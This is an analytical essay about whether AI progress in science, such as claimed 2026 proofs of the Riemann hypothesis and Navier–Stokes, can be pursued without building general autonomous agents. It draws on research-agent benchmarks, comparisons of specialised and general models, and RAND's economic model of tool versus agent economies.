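*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a production line that might soon make weapons-grade uranium. This doesn't contradict what he wrote in 2021, since a warning has to come before the disaster. He now expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

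Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Snider agrees that powerful AI is probably close but sees no reason to think catastrophe has become more likely. Superhuman research came before broad real-world autonomy, an order Snider calls lucky for safety but unplanned, since AI companies were also training their models for autonomy.

The order of events fits Ngo's forecast, but it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had also allowed for it. Suppose that Ngo's view gave a 95% chance of a proof arriving before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky's gave 80%. Someone who began undecided between them should now put Ngo's view at about 54%. (The percentages are invented, but any pair that close together would give a similar result.)

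The proof is also little evidence about whether research needs agency. Alpöge supplied some of the persistence and direction himself, through what *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls "judicious and patient prompting". Anthropic had also trained Claude, a general-purpose model, both for mathematics and for acting as an agent (in Yudkowsky's comparison, to drive both red and blue cars), so its skill at both can't show whether learning one brings the other. A better test would be to train a model hard on mathematics alone and measure whether it became more inclined to pursue goals in other areas.

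Engineering remains the harder case. A computer could check every step of the Riemann proof, but the only complete test of a nanofactory is to build it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI models' intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would make it easier to build theorem-provers that aren't general agents, but the same systems would be less likely to deliver medicines.

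### Evidence from research agents

AI research lies between mathematics and engineering because it requires experiments, but they run on a computer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models direct such experiments. It tests what *TastyBench*, a related project, calls tactical taste, or choosing how to pursue a given research goal. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

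In each task, the model under test acted as a researcher. It described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent wrote and ran the program. The model then read the report and chose the next experiment. The coding agent was the same in every run, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip and last up to five days.

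Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt and scored it by how efficiently it used the chip. A model that took 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

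Newer models were also better at making progress throughout a run. Older models such as o1 often settled on their first workable solution and then only adjusted its settings. After 30 hours of chip time, only 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The models were worse than the experts at interpreting results. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured early on how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

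Prediction matters too, because a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. Assuming that each score would repeat the previous one gives an average error of 0.61, while chance variation alone accounts for an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend, models would close 90% of it by late 2030. A model that accurate could reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs to run, without having to run any itself.

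TasteVal is a limited test of research. The models did not have to choose the problems, and every task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The models chose well among known methods, but none of the 540 final solutions Jaffe and Sherburn examined had a component that was new to the literature. The human experts produced none either.

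In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results determine the next proposal. Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, formed hypotheses about which yeast genes were responsible for particular enzymes, then grew strains of yeast to test them. Adam pursued a goal over many rounds without a person choosing each step, so by the usual definition it had some agency. But its designers fixed the goal, and it could do little except grow and measure yeast.

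A closed loop is less worrying if the system can take only a few kinds of action. The risk rises when a general-purpose model proposes the experiments and can also order chemicals, write to suppliers or change the laboratory's software. Physical experiments also leave more time for supervision. If a culture takes two days to grow, an hour of human review before each experiment slows the work by only about 2%.

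In one comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn came close to testing how much autonomy helps research. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the researcher in some runs, with a separate copy writing the code, and did everything itself in others. Its efficiency was 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 without, a difference well within chance. The model working alone cost about half as much but was slightly more likely to pursue improvements that were only noise. A research system can apparently give up direct control of its experiments without doing worse. But in both arrangements an AI chose every experiment without needing a person's approval, so the comparison didn't remove autonomy from the project.

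A fuller test would give one model the same problems under three conditions. In the first, it would have to list all its experiments at the start. In the second, it could choose each experiment after seeing the last result, but a person would approve and run it. In the third, it would choose and run the experiments without a person. If most of the improvement came from responding to results, a predictor whose experiments were run by people would lose little by not being an agent. If most of it came from removing the person, Gwern's economic argument would hold for science too, and laboratories that kept people in charge would fall behind.

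## Whether specialised systems can match general ones at research

A research system with very little agency could still do worse research than a general-purpose model because it lacks the necessary knowledge. Suppose the best AI system for biology also needs statistics, programming, good English and some idea of what suppliers can deliver. Every improvement in its biology might then bring a general system closer, and insisting on specialised systems would mean accepting worse science. How much worse depends heavily on the field. Mathematics has changed the most, because specialised systems led the field as recently as 2024.

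### Mathematics up to 2025

DeepMind built AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof for mathematics alone. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested points and lines to add to a diagram, with a program that worked out what followed from them. It learned from 100 million computer-generated examples and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the main worldwide mathematics contest for school pupils. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learned from which of its attempts passed. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. However, people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, while pupils get nine hours for all six problems.

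A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary English and kept to the pupils' time limit. Google had specially prepared its model with a collection of good solutions and some tips for Olympiad problems. OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American that they had chosen methods they hoped would also work outside mathematics, and that everything they did for the contest had to be useful for building AGI. They weren't trying to find out whether a mathematics-only system could do better.

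Aristotle, a system built for mathematics by the company Harmonic, did about as well, also solving five of the 2025 problems. It wrote proofs in Lean and used a separate program for geometry. But it also used a large language model to sketch its arguments, which makes it much broader than AlphaFold. Developers had meanwhile begun training general models with reinforcement learning, which AlphaProof relied on. The two kinds of system were coming to share methods, and the contest gave no clear reason to prefer either.

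### The open problems of 2026

Contest problems have short, known solutions, but in 2026 general models moved ahead on unsolved problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built a proof-searching program around it or aimed it at this problem. The problem was one of a collection by Paul Erdős that OpenAI used as a test. An internal version of Astra produced ten more results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of all ten at roughly $2,000.

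More famous problems followed in the autumn.

| Result | Model | People, agents and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | Unreleased OpenAI model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | About 10,000 agents, able to run code and read a stored copy of the web |
| Local smoothing, October | OpenAI model | Lean version one day after the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | One mathematician guiding the model; about 17 million lines of Lean |
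| VP ≠ VNP, November | Internal research version of Claude; separately, an OpenAI model | Claude wrote the proof, the paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company found out. On 1 September it set groups of agents to work on several famous problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the frictionless solution, and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The agents reached the answer 88 hours after the start, showing that a fluid initially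 at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

OpenAI's announcement describes the new model's unprecedented results on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics". That wording would be odd for a model that did only mathematics, although the announcement doesn't call the model general-purpose. The model was expensive to use. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at the same rate.

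The agents also had a human strategy to build on. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed an external force that wasn't smooth, which the official problem does not allow, so the missing step was to smooth it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out that a rival team's work had helped, because that team had been using OpenAI's products and the company may train on de-identified user data.

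Several of the other proofs also recombined existing mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected it to need new concepts. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that its proof relied on a newly constructed differential equation.

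Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then took over much of the work. It proposed how many times the argument should repeat a certain transformation, a step that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. The argument uses so much mathematics that he was still absorbing it when he announced the proof, and the AI's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

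VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. It means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research model of Claude found the proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Because two companies' models found proofs separately, the result probably did not depend on a peculiarity in how one of them was built.

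### What breadth contributed

These results are good evidence that a general-purpose model can do mathematics at the highest level, but weaker evidence that the model has to be general. The proofs required breadth within mathematics, including number theory and Fourier analysis, but nobody has shown that Claude's abilities outside mathematics also helped. A model trained on the whole mathematical literature, like Hubinger's STEM AI, might make many of the same connections.

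A model trained only on mathematics might also reason worse, because models may learn to reason partly from the arguments, corrections and explanations in ordinary text. Testing this would require training such a model with as much computing power as the leading general ones. The companies that can afford to do this want general models, as OpenAI's remark about its Olympiad work shows, so the comparison may never happen.

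Nearly all of the autumn's proofs depended on Lean, a narrow program that can't discover anything but can check 17 million lines, more than any person could read in a reasonable time. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed retracting so far, although several without one had. People could therefore trust the mathematics without trusting the model that wrote it, though they still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one they meant to prove. Few other sciences have a comparable checker, and a general model's success in mathematics may owe as much to Lean as to the model's general knowledge.

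### Where specialised models still lead

General models have made much less difference to the prediction of protein structures, weather and new materials. The specialised systems Google lists for this work include AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, and GNoME, which searches for stable crystals. These systems learn from scientific data rather than prose. A weather model, for example, learns from decades of temperatures, pressures and winds at points across the globe, and its designers can build the shape of the planet into the network. Giving a chatbot the same numbers as text would work much less well.

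Size doesn't seem to decide the matter either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that smaller models are outperforming larger ones in molecular biology. Its example, MSAPairformer, has 111 million parameters and beat the previous leading method. Microsoft's general base model MAI-Base-2 is about 25,000 times as large, but MSAPairformer's result doesn't show how a general-purpose model would do at the same task. In 2024, Google's GenCast weather model beat the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures, but that system was a physical simulation, so the result doesn't show how GenCast compares with a general-purpose model.

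A 2025 study from Google comes closer to a direct comparison. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues took Gemma 2, an open general-purpose language model, and trained it further on data about drugs. They tested it on 66 drug-development tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic, and compared it with the best specialised model for each. TxGemma beat the specialised model on 26 tasks, matched it on 24 and did worse on 16.

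One model with up to 27 billion parameters could therefore replace most of a collection of separate tools. It is less clear which side of the argument this supports. TxGemma was built from a general model and needed specialised data to compete, so it is a hybrid of the kind Aguirre described. Its developers also gave it a subordinate role in an agent built around Google's larger Gemini model, which planned the work and called on TxGemma for predictions about molecules.

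Google has since made that arrangement a product. *Gemini for Science* includes Science Skills, a bundle that connects AI agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database and AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The general agent selects what to look up and combines the results, while the specialised model makes the predictions. Google says this can cut hours of manual structural analysis to minutes.

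A protein-design platform from the Chinese company Matwings works in a similar way. The user describes the protein they need in ordinary language, the AI designs candidates, and robots make and test them and return the results for the next round. Hong Liang, the company's founder, told Yicai that the platform had cut the number of samples from ten thousand to hundreds and raised the success rate of each from 1% to 30% (金, *为什么AI还不会科学发现？*, 2026). Hong credited a database that links protein sequences to what the proteins do. A rival with a more capable chatbot but no such database would presumably struggle to match the platform.

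This division of labour is encouraging in one respect for someone who wants to hold back general agents, because a specialised predictor works just as well when a biologist consults it as when an agent does. Google's hours-to-minutes figure gives some idea of how much time a biologist would lose by working without the agent, at least in this sort of analysis. That time matters less in a project that then spends months on animal tests.

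### How scientists divide the work

The broadest evidence on how specialised and general AI fit together comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and MIT FutureTech. It combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of specialised models and a survey of scientists. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the inventory covered 2,690 models and the survey 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. To find the scientific uses of Gemini, the team filtered out private and educational uses, kept the occupations where research is concentrated, and then used a classifier to pick out the science. They sorted all three datasets by the same list of scientific tasks.

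Scientists used language models for general analysis, coding and writing papers, and specialised models for predictions, simulations and classification within a field, with very little overlap. The surveyed scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that language models and specialised models are economic complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. That seems likely, but the division of labour does not prove it. Better evidence would be that scientists used specialised models more after gaining access to a language model. The study also measures what scientists use, which can differ from what works best, and Google sells or supplies both kinds of model.

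On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a 42-hour week. That includes any time saved with specialised models, so if the estimate is right, an ordinary scientist who gave up general models in 2026 would have lost less than a sixth of their working time. The loss would grow as the models improved. The estimate leaves out discoveries that nobody would have made without general models, and a survey of ordinary scientists doesn't measure what 10,000 agents can do in 88 hours.

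Of the scientists who saved time, 88% spent more than a tenth of it verifying the AI's output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Faster analysis has also moved delays elsewhere. Gamble reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint. A better general model would add to that backlog unless it could also help run the experiments, whereas a specialised model that predicted which hypotheses would fail might reduce it.

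Judging by OpenAI's figures, much of what scientists ask of general models is fairly routine. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists also asked for ideas about what to investigate, but specific research questions usually came from the scientists themselves, who had ChatGPT refine or evaluate them. On average they followed up on about a third of its answers to requests for research work. They were using ChatGPT as an assistant, mostly for work that scientists did without AI until a few years ago.

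### Adding science to a weak general model

If science needs both kinds of ability, a developer may not be able to get them cheaply by teaching science to a modest general model. Weinan E, a mathematician at Peking University, thinks this approach fails. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that developers of "scientific base models" start from open general-purpose models and try to add scientific ability, and that his side's own attempts had shown the idea to be a "false proposition" (伪命题). *科学智能时代，鄂维南呼吁科研体系实现“三个打破”* (季, 2026) reports his reasoning that scientific argument, mixed types of data and complicated tools are the hardest things current models face, and that later training and added tools won't make up for an underlying model that can't reason well.

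E said China's best general models still trailed the international leaders on some tests of basic mathematical reasoning, and he called this the biggest risk to the country's scientific AI. He based his conclusion on experience and didn't present experiments in the speech, so it's hard to know how weak a model has to be before the approach fails.

TxGemma's results are probably compatible with E's claim, even though Gemma 2 was a fairly small open model and learned to predict drug properties well. E's claim concerns complex problems that take many steps. Predicting toxicity is a single judgement for which there is plenty of data, and a model can learn it without being able to plan a drug programme. The claim doesn't apply to AlphaFold, which doesn't start from a language model's reasoning.

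If E is right, building an AI that can work through a hard scientific problem requires a strong general model first, which is the reverse of science-first ordering, though better predictions of proteins or weather don't require one. E also pointed out that models need good experimental data as well as reasoning ability. These data come from instruments such as high-resolution mass spectrometers, many of which China imports.

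Another group in Shanghai is trying to cover many sciences with a single, much smaller model. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science released a model with about 11 billion parameters in July, according to 金. It handles DNA, RNA, proteins, small molecules, data about the Earth and medical images. A model like this could connect fields that AlphaFold keeps separate, without being built for office work. E would be sceptical that it can reason about what it connects.

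### Whether scientific training makes a model general

Training on science might turn a research system into a general one. If training a model on proofs also makes it better at planning, coding and following instructions, then its developers can't improve its scientific ability without improving those general skills too.

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether improving a model's mathematics also improves its other abilities. They first tested more than 20 open reasoning-tuned models on mathematics, scientific questions, coding, agent planning and ordinary instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not carried the gains over to other areas. The models differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell why, so they trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods.

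Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce solutions written by others, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right answer with its own solution. Both methods can raise scores in mathematics. The model trained with reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, but the one trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost general abilities, and its internal representations shifted further from the original model's. A plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning changes how a model writes almost every word, including words unrelated to mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning the model could already produce.

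Transfer also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning on 92,000 examples from six areas. Models improved in mathematics, coding and science even when they trained on other areas. In logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, gains mostly required training on those same tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science and much less material from the other three areas.

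*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a model already has. The researchers rewarded a Qwen model's answers at random, which could not teach it mathematics, yet its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29 points. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. This difference between families is a reason for caution about Huan and colleagues' experiment, which used a single Qwen model.

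All of these models had already trained on a large part of the internet, so the results show that practising mathematics can make a general model more capable in general, but not that it would make a narrow model general. More training on proteins would not teach AlphaFold to write, because neither its data nor its outputs involve language. A STEM AI lies somewhere between the two. It would train on technical prose and perhaps code, and reinforcement learning might develop broader abilities from that material than its developers wanted.

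The experiments also have some bearing on Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. Training on one kind of task did improve performance on another, but only under one training method, and only in a model that had already been trained on a large amount of general data. Huan and colleagues measured how well the models could plan, not whether they had become more inclined to pursue goals of their own.

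Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, hopes that science will make general models stronger. In July 2026 he said that training on code had improved models' overall reasoning during the previous year and a half, and that science would be "the next coding". He expanded on this in a September speech, published as 周 (2026), *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*, arguing that research involves longer chains of reasoning than programming. In his view, mistakes with laboratory instruments also have worse consequences than mistakes with software, so models would have to learn to use tools more reliably. Failed experiments would teach them to correct themselves, and open questions would lead them to explore without instructions.

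Zhou's argument is a forecast, and the best reason to doubt it comes from his own account of coding. Code gave models clear standards, immediate feedback and automatic checks. He describes feedback in science as scarce, slow and sometimes wrong, as when one conference rejects a paper and the next gives it an award. Mathematics with Lean has the same advantages as coding, and progress in 2026 was fastest there. Models may learn much more slowly from chemistry experiments.

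If Zhou is right, however, learning to do science would teach models most of the skills a general agent needs, which would make it harder to advance science while delaying general agents. His laboratory has built a platform that records each action, result, failure and expert judgement in a research project so that models can learn from them. Chemists at Wuhan University used it to search nearly two million possible ways of running an electrochemical process, and Zhou said it cut a project of five to ten years to one or two. The records of their work could also help to train agents for tasks unrelated to chemistry.

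## Commercial demand for general assistants

A research system that was not a general agent would still need customers. If they paid enough, its developer could stay in business without building general assistants. But by late 2026, general assistants had become a very large business, while companies devoted to science were known more for their fundraising than for their sales.

### Customers and investors

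Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. OpenAI said in September that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. Many of them pay nothing, so the figure measures use rather than spending.

OpenAI's and Meta's general models increasingly act on a user's behalf. In September OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. Meta said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Holding back more capable agents would therefore mean holding back the next version of a product that millions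 of people already use.

These totals include scientists, who use the same assistants as everyone else, so the totals don't separate demand for science from demand for office help. In 虎嗅's *深度对话：AI for Science 爆发了，但真正的天花板还没到* (2026), Cao Yuan, a former DeepMind researcher who co-founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, calls coding agents the only AI business so far with exponential growth. Programmers can run new code within seconds and see whether it works, so they are willing to hand over whole tasks. The buyer of a drug design, however, may not know whether it was any good until the drug reaches the market.

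Revenue figures are hard to find for companies devoted to science, including Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design business. Their funding is better known. Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, gives totals for Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the largest of the three amounts below.

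| Company | What it is building | Investment raised |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | AI that proposes new materials for robots to make, with high-temperature superconductors as the goal | $300 million |
| Lila Sciences | Automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials | $550 million |
| Discovery Loop | Agents that run experiments, first in machine learning | $1.2 billion |

Investors think automated research has a future. They valued Lila at about $1.23 billion in September 2025, six months after it came out of secrecy, according to Energy Connects' *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). But a company has to spend investors' money before it finds out whether customers will pay. The $2.05 billion the three companies have raised would cover about 11 days of Anthropic's operating costs at its third-quarter rate.

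### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy would give up by refusing to build autonomous agents. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can add more of them by buying computing power.

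Both economies follow a standard growth model, in which output Y depends on physical capital K, the level of technology A and the amount of labour:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1−α)

L is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents, and ω is the number of workers one agent can replace, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. The exponent α, the weight given to capital, is 0.35. In Tool World, the workforce can grow only as fast as the population, which grows 0.7% a year at the start and 0.5% by 2045. Agent World can also add agents by spending between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor.

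Technology improves through research:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is research effort, λ sets the starting pace, and φ is about 0.45. Because φ is less than 1, ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, an economy needs about 46% more research effort to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents join the research workforce, and each is worth between one and 20 human researchers. Starting sometime between 2026 and 2030, falling hardware prices also let each unit of computing power support more agents, which is how the model represents agents that copy themselves.

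Many of these numbers are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. In different parts of the study, Sytsma puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three, 3.55, 3.6 and "nearly four" times the size of Tool World's. These figures are all averages, which a few runs with explosive growth pull upwards, and that matters more than the differences between them. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's.

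Tool World comes out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents that are inefficient and short of computing power. Judging by the equations, another reason may be that human researchers in Agent World lose the productivity boost that tools give them in Tool World, so research slows down if there are hardly any agents to make up for it.

### What the model assumes

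The size of the gap mostly follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds, as he acknowledges. By definition, Tool World has a shortage of people that Agent World can fill with AI agents. Tool World's AI is also weak. After 20 years, the economy is only 3% larger than it would have been without AI, because the tools never improve during a run and help workers outside research only through better technology. The study therefore compares human-level agents with something close to the absence of AI.

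Agent World also excludes the problems that make people want to delay agents. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment and that displaced workers find something else useful to do or enjoy their leisure. Sytsma also assumes that agents can replace people perfectly, although studies find that current AI often works better alongside them. Sytsma presents the result as an upper limit on what agents could be worth.

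Even so, the economic loss from restraint is not very large by Sytsma's estimates. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice up to 2045 if its safety and other uncounted benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on how much people dislike risk. If a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of output, tools would only have to lower its probability by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. If the growth gap persists after 2045, the benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 years of output.

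That calculation is for a planner who cares about everyone. An AI company would receive part of the extra output but bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It would also have a strong reason to hurry. Sytsma estimates that if agents could copy themselves a year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's output.

A science-first economy would combine parts of both worlds. AI would do a large share of the research while people continued to do most other work, so the research equation would come from Agent World and the production equation from Tool World. Sytsma did not run this combination, but his equations allow a rough estimate. If AI multiplied research effort by ten from 2025 onwards, technology in 2045 would be about 3.6 times as advanced as without AI. Output would be about 2.3 times as high with the same stock of machines and buildings, and higher once people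 had invested some of the gains.

Growth on that scale would exceed Agent World's median. But the estimate depends heavily on the invented factor of ten, since doubling research effort would raise output by only about 13%. It also assumes that experiments would speed up as much as the thinking behind them. Still, it shows that most of the cost Sytsma finds comes from keeping AI out of research and production at the same time, and a science-first plan would keep it out of production only.

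### Whether the value lies in research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research will be the smaller part of AI's value. They aim this argument at the heads of AI companies who describe scientific discovery as the main benefit of AI.

American workers' output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development and public research each contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, together about a fifth of the total. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. Companies also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on researchers, so an AI that can do ordinary jobs has a far larger wage bill to replace than one that can only do research.

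Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research first. They reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, such as preparing tissue samples, using microscopes and writing grant applications. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, and for only one of the five most important. An AI that could do the rest would need to handle equipment, work with colleagues and manage long projects, and by then it could do most other jobs. The mathematical results of 2026 are compatible with this, because mathematics is one of the few research jobs that consist mainly of reasoning.

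Past growth is a weaker guide to what automated research could do, because it came from a limited number of human researchers and doesn't show what economies would gain from ten times as many. Erdil and Barnett themselves think a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. Measures of output also leave out much of what people want from science. For example, a cure for a disease that mostly kills retired people might hardly affect output per hour.

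In Sytsma's runs for RAND, the largest gains come when agents make up at least 90% of researchers, and the gains are small below 25%. For the 90% group, the study variously puts the advantage in yearly growth by 2045 at more than 15 points, 25 or more, and over 30. These runs can't show how much of the growth came from research, because the same stock of computing power supplies agents for research and for every other kind of work. An economy with enough agents to fill its laboratories also has a huge number of them in its offices and factories.

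Erdil and Barnett's most important point for a company that sells only science is that whoever carries out research captures only part of the benefit, while the rest goes to competitors, customers and later researchers. The developer of an office assistant can charge for the hours it saves, but someone who discovers a better way to grow crystals earns money from it only by patenting the method or keeping it secret. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies would make more money from agents that can browse the internet and use office software than from models that help biologists win Nobel Prizes.

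RAND's model gives little reason to expect such a company to profit, even though research matters more in that model. In the model, new technology immediately benefits the entire economy, and there are no companies that could own it. If the threshold at 90% is real, a science company would also have to automate nearly all of a field's research before the large gains appeared, and it would need enough money to last until then. A society could therefore afford to develop science AI first even if doing so were a poor business for the companies involved.

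### Assistants that pay for research

One way around the problem is to use revenue from assistants to fund science. A company can train one general model and sell it to programmers, office workers and scientists. Suppose that training costs $2 billion and scientists account for 5% of sales. Scientists then have to cover only $100 million of the cost, whereas a company that sold only to scientists would have to recover all $2 billion from them.

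Revenue from assistants also pays for computing power that researchers can use. In September, OpenAI's agents working on Navier–Stokes and other problems used about $15 million of computing at public prices. Anthropic earned roughly that much every two hours that quarter. A university department could not easily spend $15 million on a problem that might prove too hard.

DeepMind has depended on this kind of subsidy for much of its history. 虎嗅's *DeepMind往事* (2026) recounts that Hassabis had grown tired of repeatedly raising money and proving DeepMind's value to investors. He sold the company to Google for $650 million, computing power and the freedom to run it independently. Google's other businesses could then support a laboratory that spent years on protein folding and gave the results away.

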